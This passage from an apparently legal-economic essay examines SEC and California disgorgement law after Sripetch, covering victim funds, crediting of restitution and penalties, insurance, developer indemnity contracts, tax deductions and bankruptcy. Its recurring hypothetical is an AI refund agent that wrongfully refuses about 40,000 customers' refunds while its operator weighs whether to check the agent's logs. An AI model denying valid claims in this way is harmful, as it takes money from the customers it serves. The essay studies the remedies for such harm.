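For the refund retailer, the customers are the obvious recipients. They can be identified from the logs, and if each payment costs $1 to send, sending all 40,000 costs $40,000. In the drinks cartel, someone who bought four bottles overpaid by a dollar and probably threw away the receipt, so finding that person would cost more than the dollar. In the advert example, dividing the $300,000 among 50,000 customers would give each $6 for something they would have sold for $1. In the cartel and advert cases, a fund that helps other victims seems a better use of the money.

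*Sripetch May Prove To Be An Empty Victory For The SEC* (Smith, 2026) argues that many securities cases are like the cartel. A trader can make large profits by moving prices a fraction of a cent across millions of trades. Over five years, the SEC obtained disgorgement orders for nearly $25 billion and returned roughly $3 billion to investors. That gap overstates how hard it is to find victims, because one case accounts for $9 billion of the orders and the SEC never collects on most orders.

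### What *Sripetch* left open

The SEC no longer has to prove that investors lost money, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the money it collects must go to them. *Liu* required disgorgement to be "awarded for victims", under a statute that allows relief for the benefit of investors. Months later, Congress added a separate provision that simply authorises "disgorgement". The SEC argued that the new provision freed it from the *Liu* requirement. Baker and Erroll (2026), in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*, report that the Court assumed without deciding that the requirement still applied.

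The Court also left open what happens when the SEC can't practically pay the victims. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, had answered that question in January in *SEC v. Spartan Securities*. Island, a firm that kept shareholder records, had earned $114,520 in fees from people running a penny-stock fraud. Both sides agreed that it wasn't feasible to distribute the money to investors. The court let the money go to the Treasury because the new provision doesn't limit who can receive it, and because Island would otherwise have kept it.

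The judges cited an older case in which an employer had unlawfully withheld wages and wanted to keep whatever it couldn't deliver to the workers. The refund retailer could make the same argument about customers who have moved house. The employer lost because being unable to find the workers didn't entitle it to keep their money, and the retailer should lose for the same reason.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Supreme Court* (2026) announces a petition on behalf of Island and the other defendants. The group argues that the case had no victims, because the misleading statements went only to two private bodies that the SEC oversees and no investor saw them. This argument is stronger than saying the victims are hard to find, because if the defendants violated nobody's protected interests, an order to pay the Treasury looks a lot like a fine.

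Both sides can quote the *Sripetch* opinion. Gorsuch wrote that if a court must either take a wrongdoer's gains or let it profit because the plaintiff is no worse off, "equity traditionally prefers the first outcome". But Barnes & Thornburg's *The SEC Won Unanimously and One Justice Just Drew the Map* points to the opinion's warning that if the SEC kept disgorged money for the Treasury as a disguised fine, defendants might be able to demand a jury, as they can when the agency seeks penalties. Foley & Lardner, in *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026), expects much of the litigation to concern insider trading, where the SEC normally can't identify victims.

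Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote separately, thinks defendants should already have a right to a jury. Cadigan and colleagues give two of his reasons. The first is that SEC disgorgement resembles an ordinary legal claim for money more than it resembles a traditional equitable remedy such as a constructive trust, which gives the claimant particular property that the defendant holds. The second is that Congress separated disgorgement from equitable relief when it amended the statute in 2021. Federal appeals courts have split on the question.

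If Thomas is right, a defendant could get a jury but lose the ability to object when the SEC sends the money to the Treasury. The rule that the money must go to victims comes from equity, so it may not apply to a legal remedy.

All of this concerns the SEC in federal court. States have their own jury rules, and Delaware's highest court has declined to apply the Supreme Court's ruling on SEC penalties to a state securities fraud case, according to Law360's *Del. High Court Says Jarkesy Doesn't Extend To State Cases*.

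### California's fund for unpaid victims

Under California's section 12527.6, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, a court may order disgorgement when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition or false advertising laws. The money goes into the Victims of Consumer Fraud Restitution Fund. If the legislature releases it, the attorney general can use it to pay victims in other cases the office has brought, where a court ordered restitution (the return of victims' money) but the company never paid.

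The bill behind the section passed the Assembly 74 to 0, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Assemblymember Maienschein Announce Bill to Compensate Victims* (2023) explains that Bonta wanted it because of Corinthian Colleges, a chain of for-profit schools. In 2016, a court ordered the company to pay $820 million to students it had defrauded, but it went bankrupt and didn't pay.

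The fund may not be able to do much. If every case brought in $300,000, as in the advert example, it would take more than 2,700 cases to cover the Corinthian students alone.

The fund could also receive money from California's suit against OpenAI, which relies partly on the unfair competition law. If the court orders disgorgement under section 12527.6, the profits will go towards customers whom other companies cheated, and Hugging Face will get none of them. That is reasonable if the profits came from misleading OpenAI's customers, but it would not repair the damage from the attack.

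The section also requires the court to take account of any restitution and civil penalties it has ordered. Suppose the refund retailer made the $300,000 Christmas profit on top of the $2 million it has to return to its customers. If the court also ordered it to pay the whole $2.3 million into the fund, the retailer would pay the $2 million twice. The court should order it to pay at most $300,000 into the fund.

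Crediting penalties against disgorgement is harder to justify. Subtracting the whole penalty would be a mistake, and "take into account" doesn't necessarily require it. In the monitoring example, checking the agent was worthwhile for the retailer only if it faced a penalty of at least about $5.3 million on top of disgorgement. If a court deducted that penalty from the $2 million, nothing would remain to disgorge. The retailer would pay only $5.3 million when caught, and would expect to make about $200,000 by not checking.

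California courts could order a penalty that large. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so if each wrongful refusal counts as one violation, the limit for 40,000 refusals is $100 million. A penalty of about $133 per refusal would be enough.

### Paying twice for the same refund

Crediting also matters when an agency and the victims both sue. If the retailer disgorges $2 million and the agency passes it on as refunds, the customers have still lost $500,000 in time and trouble. If a court then awarded them the full $2.5 million, the retailer would pay for the refunds twice.

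The table assumes that every customer sues successfully after the retailer has disgorged $2 million.

| Who gets the $2 million | Does it reduce the damages? | Retailer pays | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Customers | No | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Treasury | Yes | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Treasury | No | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |

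The first row is the only one where the retailer pays exactly for the harm and everyone is compensated in full. When the money goes to the Treasury, the court has to either undercompensate the customers or overcharge the retailer. If it must choose, it should overcharge the retailer, because the customers did nothing wrong. But it would be better for the Treasury to hold the money for a few years and pay customers who prove their claims.

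A fund creates the same difficulty if it spends the retailer's money on other companies' victims before the retailer's own customers have made their claims. An agency should therefore pay the company's victims first and send the fund only what is left.

### When somebody else pays the bill

An order to pay $2 million doesn't deter a retailer that can recover the money from its insurer. The best-known American dispute about this began with Bear Stearns, a brokerage that the SEC accused of helping clients trade improperly in mutual funds. Bear Stearns agreed to pay $160 million labelled disgorgement and a $90 million civil penalty, according to Simpson Thacher's *New York Court Of Appeals Rules That SEC Settlement Payment Is Not* (2021). Its successor, J.P. Morgan Securities, wanted insurers including Vigilant to cover $140 million of the disgorgement.

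The policy excluded "fines or penalties imposed by law". An intermediate court sided with the insurers in 2018, relying on the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling about time limits (The D&O Diary, *New York's Highest Court Holds SEC Disgorgement Payment Not a Penalty*, 2021). In November 2021, New York's highest court reversed that decision. It held that the payment was meant to compensate, and that the parties had measured it by investors' losses and other people's gains (*$140 million SEC Disgorgement Payment Not a "Penalty" and Insurable*). Lowenstein Sandler's *New York's Highest Court Says D&O Insurers Must Cover Disgorgement Payments* adds that public policy didn't bar coverage either.

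The ruling would only weakly support the refund retailer, because the gains in that case belonged largely to Bear Stearns' clients, while the retailer's $2 million is its own gain. If an insurer reimbursed the retailer for that sum, the retailer would keep the profit from its refusals and other policyholders would pay for it through their premiums.

In the monitoring example, managers under strict disgorgement were $700,000 better off on average if they ignored the agent's logs. If an insurer covers the disgorgement and charges the same premium whether or not anyone reads the logs, that figure rises to $1 million, the same as if there were no disgorgement. If the insurer instead charged retailers that don't read the logs an extra $300,000, its expected cost, the figure would return to $700,000. So even accurate pricing would only restore the weak incentive to monitor that disgorgement provides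 without insurance.

Insurance is much better for compensation, because an insurer can pay customers when the retailer can't. The sensible compromise is to let companies insure the $500,000 of harm above the gain, but not the gain itself.

A contract with the developer can have the same effect as insurance. The developer might promise to reimburse the retailer for whatever the agent's mistakes cost it. If the retailer then disgorges $2 million, the developer reimburses it, and the retailer still has the money it should have paid its customers. The developer, which earned $6,000 at 10 cents a claim, loses almost $2 million.

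A good argument for letting such contracts cover harm is that the developer may be able to correct the model for every shop at once, and the prospect of paying for customers' wasted time gives it a reason to do so. No similar argument supports reimbursing the retailer for the gain it has to give up. A court could refuse to enforce that part of the contract, or an agency could settle only if the retailer promises not to claim that reimbursement.

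A powerful developer might instead shift the cost to the retailer. If the developer took 10% of the savings and had to disgorge that $200,000, a contract requiring the retailer to reimburse the developer would let it keep its unlawful gain. The same limit should apply to both companies.

### Tax

Under American tax law, where the money goes affects how much the company ends up paying. Companies generally can't deduct payments to a government over a violation of law, but WilmerHale's *Final Section 162(f) Regulations Liberalize Opportunities to Deduct Disgorgement and Other Payments* (2021) describes an exception for restitution. Under the 2021 regulations, disgorgement can qualify if the order identifies it as restitution, it doesn't exceed the company's net profits, and it meets other conditions listed by Mondaq (2021). It doesn't qualify if the order sends the money to the government's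 general account for enforcement or other discretionary purposes.

Letting a company deduct disgorged profits is usually fair, though it may sound like a discount for breaking the law. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the retailer would have paid $420,000 in tax on its $2 million gain and kept $1.58 million. If it repays $2 million to customers and deducts the payment, it gets the $420,000 back and has no net gain or loss. If it instead pays the Treasury and can't deduct the payment, it ends up $420,000 worse off than if its agent had obeyed the law.

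That extra loss is a small penalty, though an odd one, because its size depends on the tax rate and on who receives the money. It also wouldn't deter a company that expects not to be caught. With a 30% chance of being caught, the retailer would still expect to make $980,000 after tax.

Ropes & Gray's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Deductions of Certain Settlement Payments to Governments* (2021) explains that a payment to a segregated fund may be deductible as restitution or remediation. It is unclear whether California's fund would qualify, because the fund keeps the money separate but spends it on people harmed by a different company.

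### A company with nothing left

Insolvency weakens both deterrence and compensation. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank has little reason to care whether a court would order it to pay $2 million or $20 million. Its owners may also have taken the profits out before anyone sues. Requiring companies to carry insurance would help victims, provided the insurer can recover the gain from the company or from owners who received it.

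Large penalties can also take money from victims when a company fails. Suppose the retailer goes bankrupt with $3 million left for its unsecured creditors. It owes $4 million to suppliers, $2.5 million to customers and a $5.3 million penalty to the state. If all of them were paid in proportion to what they were owed, the customers would get about $640,000. If the state were paid only after the others had been paid in full, the customers would get about $1.15 million. When an American company liquidates under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, penalties that don't compensate for an actual financial loss generally come after ordinary unsecured claims, so the customers would get the larger sum.
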